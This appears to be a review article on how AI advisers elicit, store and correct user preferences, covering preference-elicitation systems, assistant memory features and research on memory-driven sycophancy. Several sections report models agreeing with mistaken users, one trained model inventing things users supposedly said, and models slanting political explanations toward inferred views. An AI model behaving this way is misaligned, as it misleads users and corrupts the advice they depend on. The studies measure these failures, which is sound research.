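Some preferences tend to go together. People who want detailed explanations often want worked examples too, so an answer about one is evidence about the other. CAPE, a system built by Bose and colleagues, learns these patterns from complete profiles of other users, then asks a new user five questions and predicts the rest of their preferences. In tests on medical, mathematical and other reasoning tasks, its responses matched simulated users' preferences 80.8 per cent of the time, compared with 68.5 per cent for a language model that learned to ask questions by trial and error.

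Most of CAPE's advantage came from the patterns, and choosing each question based on earlier answers saved only about one question per conversation. The chess models also needed data on other players to learn much from a short record. A developer may therefore gain more from good data on people in general than from a better way of choosing questions.

*GUIDE* (Tiwari, Jabarian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for recommending investments that learns from open-ended answers as well as choices. A language model judges how strongly a remark such as "I love volatility" bears on each preference, and the program then updates its probabilities as it would after a choice. The system can also ask about strict rules, which a set of weights can't express. It takes its prior from a national survey of investors.

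Comparing different kinds of question by expected information gain caused a new problem, because some kinds have high expected gains but rarely produce large ones. GUIDE therefore also factors in how well each kind has worked recently. With simulated investors, its early recommendations were better than OPEN's, but using several kinds of question made its later recommendations less stable.

The tests of BED-LLM, CAPE and GUIDE all used simulated users who answered from a fixed profile, which removes the main reasons asking a person might fail. When Bose and colleagues made their simulated users more talkative, for example, the language model trained by trial and error began to invent things the user had supposedly said earlier. The simulated users accepted these claims, though a real person would probably have objected.

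### The same preference in three forms

Most of these studies compare one way of asking with another. *Do LLMs Recognize Your Preferences?* (Zhao, Hong and colleagues, 2025) instead compares stating a preference with revealing it in other ways. Its test, PrefEval, has 1,000 preferences, each in three forms: the user states the preference in a sentence, reveals it by accepting or rejecting options, or mentions it once during a conversation about something else. The user later asks a question to which the obvious answer would be wrong for them, so an assistant that gives generic advice will usually fail. For example, someone who dislikes jazz asks what to do in New Orleans.

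Six models from 2023 and 2024 followed preferences more accurately when users stated them than when users revealed them through choices or passing remarks, even when the question came soon after the preference. The Claude and Llama models had more trouble with passing remarks than with choices, while the Mistral models had more trouble with choices. For this comparison, the researchers reminded the models to consider the user's preferences before answering.

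Without the reminder, the models soon stopped following even stated preferences. Accuracy fell from about 80 per cent just after the statement to below 30 per cent after five turns of unrelated conversation, and was close to zero between 30 and 300 turns. The researchers also tested three stronger models on stated preferences about restaurants. These are the percentages of replies that followed the preference:

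| Model | 10 turns, no reminder | 10 turns, reminder | 300 turns, no reminder | 300 turns, reminder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 7 | 45 | 2 | 2 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 7 | 91 | 9 | 5 |
| o1-preview | 50 | 98 | 14 | 98 |

With a reminder, o1-preview did as well after 300 turns as after 10, so it could still find the preference but often didn't use it unprompted. The original six models showed a similar gap. After about ten turns, most followed a stated preference in fewer than 10 per cent of their written replies, but they picked the one suitable answer out of four 42 to 74 per cent of the time.

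Newer models may do much better, but asking a good question helps only if the adviser uses the answer in later decisions. A developer could make this more likely by storing each answer separately and showing it to the model again whenever it gives advice.

PrefEval also assumes that what the user says is true. It therefore shows which form of a preference a model follows best, but a real partner's past behaviour could still predict their choices better than their statements do.

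### Elicited preferences and play in games

In *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts (2026) tested whether preferences measured by simple questions predict behaviour in games. Their only subjects were the language models Gemma 4 31B, Muse Glimmer 30B and Qwen 3.8 27B.

The questions came from fifteen tests of one-off choices, such as how to divide tokens with another player or how many to give up for the environment. The models also played three games of up to five rounds with a partner whose rule they knew. In one game, each player receives 10 tokens a round and can contribute some of them. Each contributed token returns less than one token to the contributor but more than one to the two players together.

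A small contribution might mean a player is selfish, or only that it failed to look ahead. The researchers therefore estimated preferences and decision errors together. The preferences covered a player's own payoff, the partner's payoff, inequality and the environment. The errors included looking only one round ahead, repeating the last move and choosing at random.

In the one-off choices, all three models gave the other player's payoff about as much weight as their own. In the games, they gave the partner's payoff almost no weight and also gave less weight to the environment. Predictions based on the one-off choices consistently underestimated the models' own earnings in the last round. The last round has nothing after it to plan for, so a failure to look ahead can't explain the difference.

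The researchers gave the models written priorities, such as caring only about the environment, and estimated each model's preferences and errors from its play in one game. These estimates usually predicted the model's choices in another game at least as well as the assumption that it followed its written priorities perfectly.

Abels and colleagues note that tests of this kind do predict people's behaviour when real rewards are at stake, and these results don't show otherwise. The findings matter more for developers who use a language model as a simulated partner. If the model's answers and play reflect different preferences, an adviser that learns from the answers will seem to misjudge the partner even when it has interpreted the answers correctly.

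### Clients who are unsure what they want

People often seek advice because they don't know enough to decide alone, which also makes them harder to question. Takayanagi, Izumi and colleagues (2025), in *Are Generative AI Agents Effective Personalized Financial Advisors?*, studied this with 64 people and included 60 in the analysis. Each participant read a short description of an investor and played that person in conversation with an adviser based on Llama 3.1 8B, a small language model. The adviser spent about five minutes asking about the investor's preferences, then discussed four companies. A human expert also questioned three participants for each investor.

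The table shows the percentage of the investor's preferences that each adviser identified. Random guessing would have been right half the time.

| Investor | Human expert | Language model |
|---|---|---|
| Wants growth, mainly in healthcare | 78 | 78 |
| Wants a steady income | 89 | 82 |
| Takes risks on undervalued companies | 89 | 53 |

Some of the model's errors with the risk-taking investor came from the participants. Some confused growth stocks, which people buy expecting the company to grow quickly, with value stocks, which look cheap for what the company is worth. Others contradicted themselves, as a participant might by asking for companies that sell non-essential goods but also for stocks that hold up in a recession, when people tend to cut back on those goods. When participants were unsure or inconsistent, the model was more likely to record preferences they had never expressed.

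After the discussions, each participant ranked the four companies, and the researchers compared the ranking with an expert's. The average correlation was 0.11 when the adviser had no information about the investor and 0.31 when it had gathered information by asking questions. It was 0.48 when the adviser had identified more than half of the investor's preferences and −0.23 when it had not.

Takayanagi and colleagues take the negative figure as evidence that an adviser with the wrong preferences can lead people to worse decisions. That may well be true, but this comparison can't prove it, because participants who misunderstood their investor would have given the adviser bad answers and also ranked the companies badly on their own. To separate the effect of bad advice from that of the participants' misunderstanding, the researchers could have randomly given some advisers the wrong preferences.

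Participants mostly couldn't tell which adviser had information about them. On a scale from 1 to 7, they rated how well the adviser understood their needs at 5.76 without the information and 5.72 with it. In another comparison, they were more willing to use an adviser with an extroverted manner than a conscientious one, although their rankings were further from the expert's after talking to the extroverted one. A client's satisfaction is therefore a poor check on whether an adviser has understood them.

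The expert's results show that a skilled questioner can learn a lot even from people who don't know the terminology. An adviser could avoid some of the confusion by asking about situations instead of terms, for example whether the client would keep a share that had lost a third of its price. But the participants were unsure how to describe someone else's preferences, whereas real clients may not yet have settled preferences of their own.

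### Preferences that the question helps to create

Expected information gain assumes that the partner already has a preference and that the question only uncovers it. *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (Sarah Lichtenstein and Paul Slovic, 1971) casts doubt on this. People often chose a gamble with a good chance of a small win over one with a poor chance of a large win, but put a higher price on the second.

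Suppose a partner can have either a 90 per cent chance of 40 points or a 10 per cent chance of 360, which are both worth 36 points on average. They choose the first. But when asked how many guaranteed points each gamble is worth to them, they say 30 for the first and 45 for the second. An adviser that relied on these answers would recommend the gamble the partner turned down.

A common explanation is that setting a price draws people's attention to the size of the prize, while choosing draws it to the chance of winning. If so, people partly construct their preference as they answer, and a different question would have produced a different one. More questions of the same kind would make the adviser more confident without bringing it closer to a preference the partner already held. Pedroni and colleagues suggested something similar about risk tolerance.

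The economists David Grether and Charles Plott tried to discredit this finding in *Economic Theory of Choice and the Preference Reversal Phenomenon* (1979), but people still reversed their preferences when real money was at stake. Plott later argued that people discover stable preferences through practice and feedback. If so, the objection applies mainly to unfamiliar decisions, and an adviser could trust an experienced player's answers about their own game more than a new investor's answers about shares.

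The objection also applies to watching. A partner's choices depend partly on which options are offered and how the screen presents them, so a play history may also record constructed preferences. An adviser can reduce the problem by asking questions in the same form as the decision the partner will face. If the partner will choose between two gambles, the adviser should ask which they would choose, not what each is worth. If two forms of a question produce conflicting answers, the adviser should treat the preference as unsettled and show the partner the conflict.

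### Letting the partner correct the inference

An adviser can also combine watching and asking by inferring a preference from the partner's choices, stating it in words and letting the partner correct it. In *From Weights to Words*, Wojtowicz, Nayak and Andreas (2026) tested this in experiments with 450 people judging moral dilemmas and 449 choosing films.

To find preferences it could put into words, their program had a language model give reasons for choosing each option in many pairs, then condensed the reasons into ten qualities, such as emotional depth, humour and suspense for films. Each participant made 20 choices. After each choice, some participants saw what the program had inferred about three of the qualities, for example that they loved emotional depth. One group could confirm or remove each inference, and another could change it on a five-point scale from "skip" to "love". The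 program then fitted its model to the choices while keeping the model close to the corrected inferences.

The researchers measured how accurately the program predicted choices that it had not used for fitting. The table gives the change in percentage points.

| Change to the program | Moral dilemmas | Films |
|---|---|---|
| Using the ten qualities instead of ten random combinations of features | +8.1 | +6.8 |
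| Also letting people confirm or remove inferences | +4.5 | −0.7 |
| Also letting people change inferences on the scale | +2.3 | +2.6 |

The ten qualities brought the largest gains, even though participants in that comparison never saw them. Knowing which qualities people are likely to care about helped the program decide which of the many differences between two films mattered. Corrections helped further in three of the four cases. Neither kind of correction was better in both experiments, so the results don't show which one an adviser should offer.

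Corrections helped most when the partner had made only a few choices. After more choices, the versions with and without corrections became about equally accurate. This suggests that an adviser should show its inferences early, when it has the least evidence and a correction can save the partner from several rounds of bad advice.

People preferred the summaries that took account of their corrections in every case, including the film case in which confirming and removing inferences had not improved the predictions. Wojtowicz and colleagues could measure this gap between preference and accuracy because they also had each person's choices. A partner may approve of a description because it is flattering or because they helped to write it, and may then try to live up to it. An adviser should therefore keep checking even an approved description against what the partner does.

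The wording of an inference also affects what the adviser can learn from the reply. If it tells the partner in the 40-point game, "You like to play safe," a cautious partner would agree, but so might one who wrongly thinks the gamble rarely pays off. If the adviser instead says, "You take the sure 40 even though the gamble wins half the time," the misinformed partner has a reason to object. The adviser can choose statements the way it chooses questions, by looking for ones to which its remaining hypotheses predict different replies.

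## What deployed assistants show about long-term partner models

Millions of people already use assistants that infer things about them and let them correct those inferences. These assistants store information about each user in a memory that carries over between conversations. Developers document how users can control this memory, but outside researchers have mostly had to build their own versions or test similar products to measure its effect on advice.

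### What assistants keep and what users can change

A language model can use information from an earlier conversation only if the software around it adds that information to the text the model reads. The software can save individual facts, keep a running summary, or search past conversations for relevant passages (retrieval).

According to OpenAI's *Memory in ChatGPT*, ChatGPT can draw on saved memories, past chats, files and connected apps such as Gmail. An older version keeps a list of separate memories, while a newer one continually updates a broader summary. Users can read and correct the summary or tell ChatGPT not to mention something again. Telling it not to mention something leaves the original chat or file in place, and deleting a chat doesn't necessarily delete a memory saved from it.

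Claude, the assistant made by Anthropic, saves topics during a conversation, such as the user's job or working style. Anthropic's *Use Claude’s chat search and memory to build on previous context* explains that users can read, edit or delete each topic, and that paying users can also have Claude search their past chats. Deleting a chat does not delete the memories made from it. According to Google's *Gemini adds Temporary Chats and new personalization features*, Gemini uses past chats for personalisation by default, but users can turn this off in a setting.

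Users can't always see everything an assistant may use. OpenAI warns that the summary can omit details and that the sources listed under a reply may not include every factor that shaped it. A user could correct "prefers cautious investments" if it appeared in the summary, but would have no reason to look for an inference it omitted.

### Profiles and agreement

Memory can make an assistant more sycophantic, meaning that it agrees with or flatters users even when this makes its advice worse. Jain, Park and colleagues (2025) studied this with real conversations in *Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*. For two weeks, 38 students used a chatbot that ran on GPT 4.1 Mini for their everyday questions, making an average of 90 requests each.

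The researchers then asked five models for advice on ten personal conflicts adapted from an online forum, whose readers had judged the person asking to be in the wrong. The models answered with no context, with a student's full conversations, or with a memory profile distilled from those conversations. The researchers counted a reply as sycophantic if it didn't suggest that the user had done anything wrong.

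| Model | Sycophantic replies without context | Change with full conversations (percentage points) | Change with a memory profile (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 30% | +12 | +45 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 36% | +2 | +33 |
| GPT 4.1 Mini | 73% | +4 | +16 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 61% | +25 | No significant change |
| GPT 5.1 | 41% | No significant change | No significant change |

For three of the models, a short profile had a much larger effect than the conversations it came from. The profile came with an instruction to personalise the reply, and Jain and colleagues suggest that this instruction may have mattered more than the information about the user. Two other results support this suggestion. How well a model understood a student's personality made no significant difference, and adding conversations unrelated to the student still raised sycophancy by 9 points for Gemini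 and 15 for Llama. An assistant can therefore become more agreeable without learning anything about its user. Giving the models the same instruction with a stranger's profile would show how much the profile's content matters.

The way software extracts memories can also cause sycophancy. *Recalling Too Well* (Bensal, Magnuson and colleagues, 2026) simulated conversations in which a user expressed a mistaken belief, then tested whether models would later give the wrong answer that followed from it. It counted only questions that a model had answered correctly without any context. On moral questions, GPT-5.2 switched to the wrong answer 5.7 per cent of the time when it could read the whole earlier conversation. When it used a commercial memory product instead, it switched 18 per cent of the time with Zep, 34 per cent with MemOS and 41 per cent with Mem0. On scientific and medical questions,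 the products raised the rate only from 1.1 per cent to between 2.6 and 3.7 per cent.

The likely cause is that these products save short extracts, mostly of what the user said, so they keep the user's claim but often lose the assistant's objection. When the simulated user accepted the objection and withdrew the claim, the rate with Mem0 on moral questions fell from 42 to 7 per cent. Memory also helped models correct many of their own mistakes when the user had been right.

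Pulipaka, Chen and colleagues (2026) report a far higher rate in *PersistBench*. They gave 18 models a list of memories that included a user's beliefs, then asked questions that called for an objective answer. The typical model failed on nearly 98 per cent of the questions, and the best, GPT-5.2, failed on 59 per cent. The researchers say these cases approximate the risk in real use, but they had searched for cases that made models fail, and they counted a question as failed if any of three replies was bad. The figures are therefore better for comparing models than for estimating how often users get such replies.

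### Evidence or deference

An assistant may move towards a user's opinion because it is sycophantic or because the opinion is evidence. *BASIL* (Atwell, Heydari and colleagues, 2025) separates the two by asking a model for the same probability three times: with no opinion in the prompt, with an opinion from a named third person, and with the same opinion from the user. If the model moves further for the user than for the third person, the paper treats the extra movement as sycophancy. The questions were about how a conversation would end and whether an action was moral or culturally acceptable.

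GPT-4o mini responded mostly to the opinion itself. Its average shifts would move an estimate of 50 per cent to 58 per cent when a third person held the opinion, and to 60 per cent when the user did. For Llama 3.2 3B, a much smaller model, the figures are 48 and 63 per cent, so nearly all of its movement depended on whether the user held the opinion.

Atwell and colleagues also applied Bayes' rule to each model's stated probabilities to calculate what it should have concluded. Sycophancy usually increased the error of models that had already overreacted to the evidence. It reduced the error of models that had underreacted, but only because it happened to push them in the right direction.

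The researchers then trained Llama 3.2 1B on its own estimates that best followed Bayes' rule. The extra shift for the user fell from 1.16 to 0.12 in log-odds. But the shift for a third person rose from about zero to 0.66, so the trained model treated the two alike partly by deferring more to the third person. A developer who measured only the gap between the two shifts would overestimate the improvement.

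Comparing the user with a third person makes sense when both know equally little about the question, but not when the question is what the user wants, because the user has better evidence about that than anyone else. Suppose the misinformed partner in the 40-point game says that the gamble pays off 30 per cent of the time. The adviser should become more confident that the partner believes this, but keep its own estimate of the odds. If its memory stores the 30 per cent figure as a fact rather than as the partner's belief, later advice will repeat the partner's mistake.

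### When advice shapes the record

*Toward Personalized LLM-Powered Agents* (Xu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes personalisation as a loop in which the assistant acts on its model of the user and the user's response refines that model. The loop can also reinforce a mistake. Suppose a risk-neutral partner takes the sure 40 once by accident. An adviser that initially thought caution and risk-neutrality equally likely now gives caution a 75 per cent probability, so it recommends the sure 40. The partner is busy and follows this advice for two rounds. If the adviser doesn't account for its influence on those two choices, it becomes 97 per cent confident that the partner is cautious.

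One remedy is to record which choices the adviser recommended and to allow for the chance that the partner simply complied. If the adviser assumes that the partner complies without thinking half the time, the two advised choices raise its estimate of the partner's caution only to 86 per cent. If it assumes that the partner always complies, the estimate should stay at 75 per cent. Refusals are more informative, because a partner who gambles against the advice can't have been complying. The adviser should learn as much from that gamble as from one it gave no advice on.

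The adviser would need to estimate how readily each partner follows its advice, which varies widely. In *Diplomacy*, novices accepted about a third of the suggested moves and veterans about 6 per cent. The adviser could avoid having to estimate this by asking what the partner plans to do before giving any advice.

There does not yet seem to be a published test of these remedies with a deployed assistant, or a measurement of how serious the problem is. The closest evidence comes from the changes that Bensal and colleagues made to Mem0 to reduce sycophancy:

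| Version of Mem0 | Sycophancy on moral questions | Accuracy on a separate memory test |
|---|---|---|
| Unchanged | 41.0% | 73.6% |
| With a warning that memories may contain misconceptions | 26.5% | 72.6% |
| With the assistant's replies included in extraction | 20.3% | 75.2% |
| With a summary of both sides instead of extracts | 12.8% | 75.7% |

Including the assistant's replies halved sycophancy, but the software typically recorded the assistant's corrections as part of the user's own view. In a model of a partner's preferences, this error would record the adviser's recommendations as the partner's own wishes. Bensal and colleagues recommend keeping both views and recording who held each, but they did not test this.

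### Profiles that no longer fit

A partner's preferences can change, and an adviser that gives every past choice equal weight will be slow to notice. Suppose a partner takes the sure 40 ten times and then becomes risk-neutral. If the adviser initially considered caution and risk-neutrality equally likely, it would need to see eight gambles in a row before it considered them equally likely again. If it reduced the weight of every earlier choice by 10 per cent each round, four gambles would be enough, but it would also discount useful evidence about a partner who hadn't changed.

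There is little evidence on how well assistants handle such changes. OpenAI and Anthropic both describe memories that update as users mention new information, but neither reports in its documentation how well this works. The simulated users who withdrew a claim did so within the same conversation, which is easier to handle than a taste that changes gradually over a year. Bensal and colleagues expect their summaries to get worse as a history grows, because the software has no way to reconcile new statements with old ones.

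A profile can also be accurate in one setting and misleading in another. Pulipaka and colleagues tested models on deliberately difficult cases in which some of the stored memories about the user were irrelevant to the question. Those memories distorted the typical model's reply in 53 per cent of cases, with rates ranging from 4 per cent for GPT-5.2 to 91 per cent for a version of Qwen3. The problem was worst when memories about a user's education affected answers about health. Some replies even applied the user's traits to another person the user had asked about.

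Filtering memories involves a trade-off. When the researchers passed on only memories that closely resembled the question, average leakage fell from 50 per cent to zero and sycophancy from 88 per cent to 14 per cent. But models failed to make full use of helpful memories 97 per cent of the time, up from 20 per cent. Having a language model select the memories cut leakage to 31 per cent and lost much less useful information, but barely affected sycophancy.

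Keeping a separate memory for each activity is a simpler safeguard. Claude keeps one for each project, and ChatGPT has a similar option. This seems especially sensible for risk tolerance, since people's caution in one task is a poor predictor of their caution in another.

### Traits that users never disclosed

An assistant can infer private traits from ordinary requests. Jain and colleagues had two models guess each student's political views from two weeks of conversations, which were mostly about studying, writing and practical matters. Students rated 45 per cent of Claude Sonnet 4's guesses and 71 per cent of GPT 4.1 Mini's as at least somewhat accurate. A vague description can seem accurate to almost anyone, so these figures may overstate how much the models had inferred about each student.

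The guesses were still related to the models' answers. When a model had described a student's politics very accurately, the student rated its explanations of government policy a quarter to half a point closer to their own views on a four-point scale than when the model had made no guess. A user could therefore receive politically slanted information without having mentioned politics or knowing that the assistant had inferred their views.

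By default, Claude doesn't save information about sensitive topics such as health, religion or politics in memory, and Anthropic lists some information that Claude never saves, including immigration status. These rules don't prevent a model from inferring a trait from the current conversation or from past chats that it searches. Deleting a stored trait may not be enough if the assistant can infer it again from other chats.

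### What outsiders cannot measure

Jain and colleagues could not study the memory features of commercial chatbots directly, because developers don't make them available through the interfaces researchers use for experiments. They built their memory profiles with a simple published method instead, and the companies' own methods may work better or worse. Pulipaka and colleagues based their prompt on prompts extracted from real assistants, but had language models invent the memories.

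Outsiders can't tell how often a deployed assistant's memory is wrong, how often it changes a reply, or whether users do better as a result. Developers could withhold memory from a random sample of conversations and compare the results. Comparing people who leave memory on with people who turn it off would be less reliable, since the two groups probably differ in other ways. Developers would also need to ask users what they had wanted, because a user who accepts advice and returns the next day may still have been better served by different advice.
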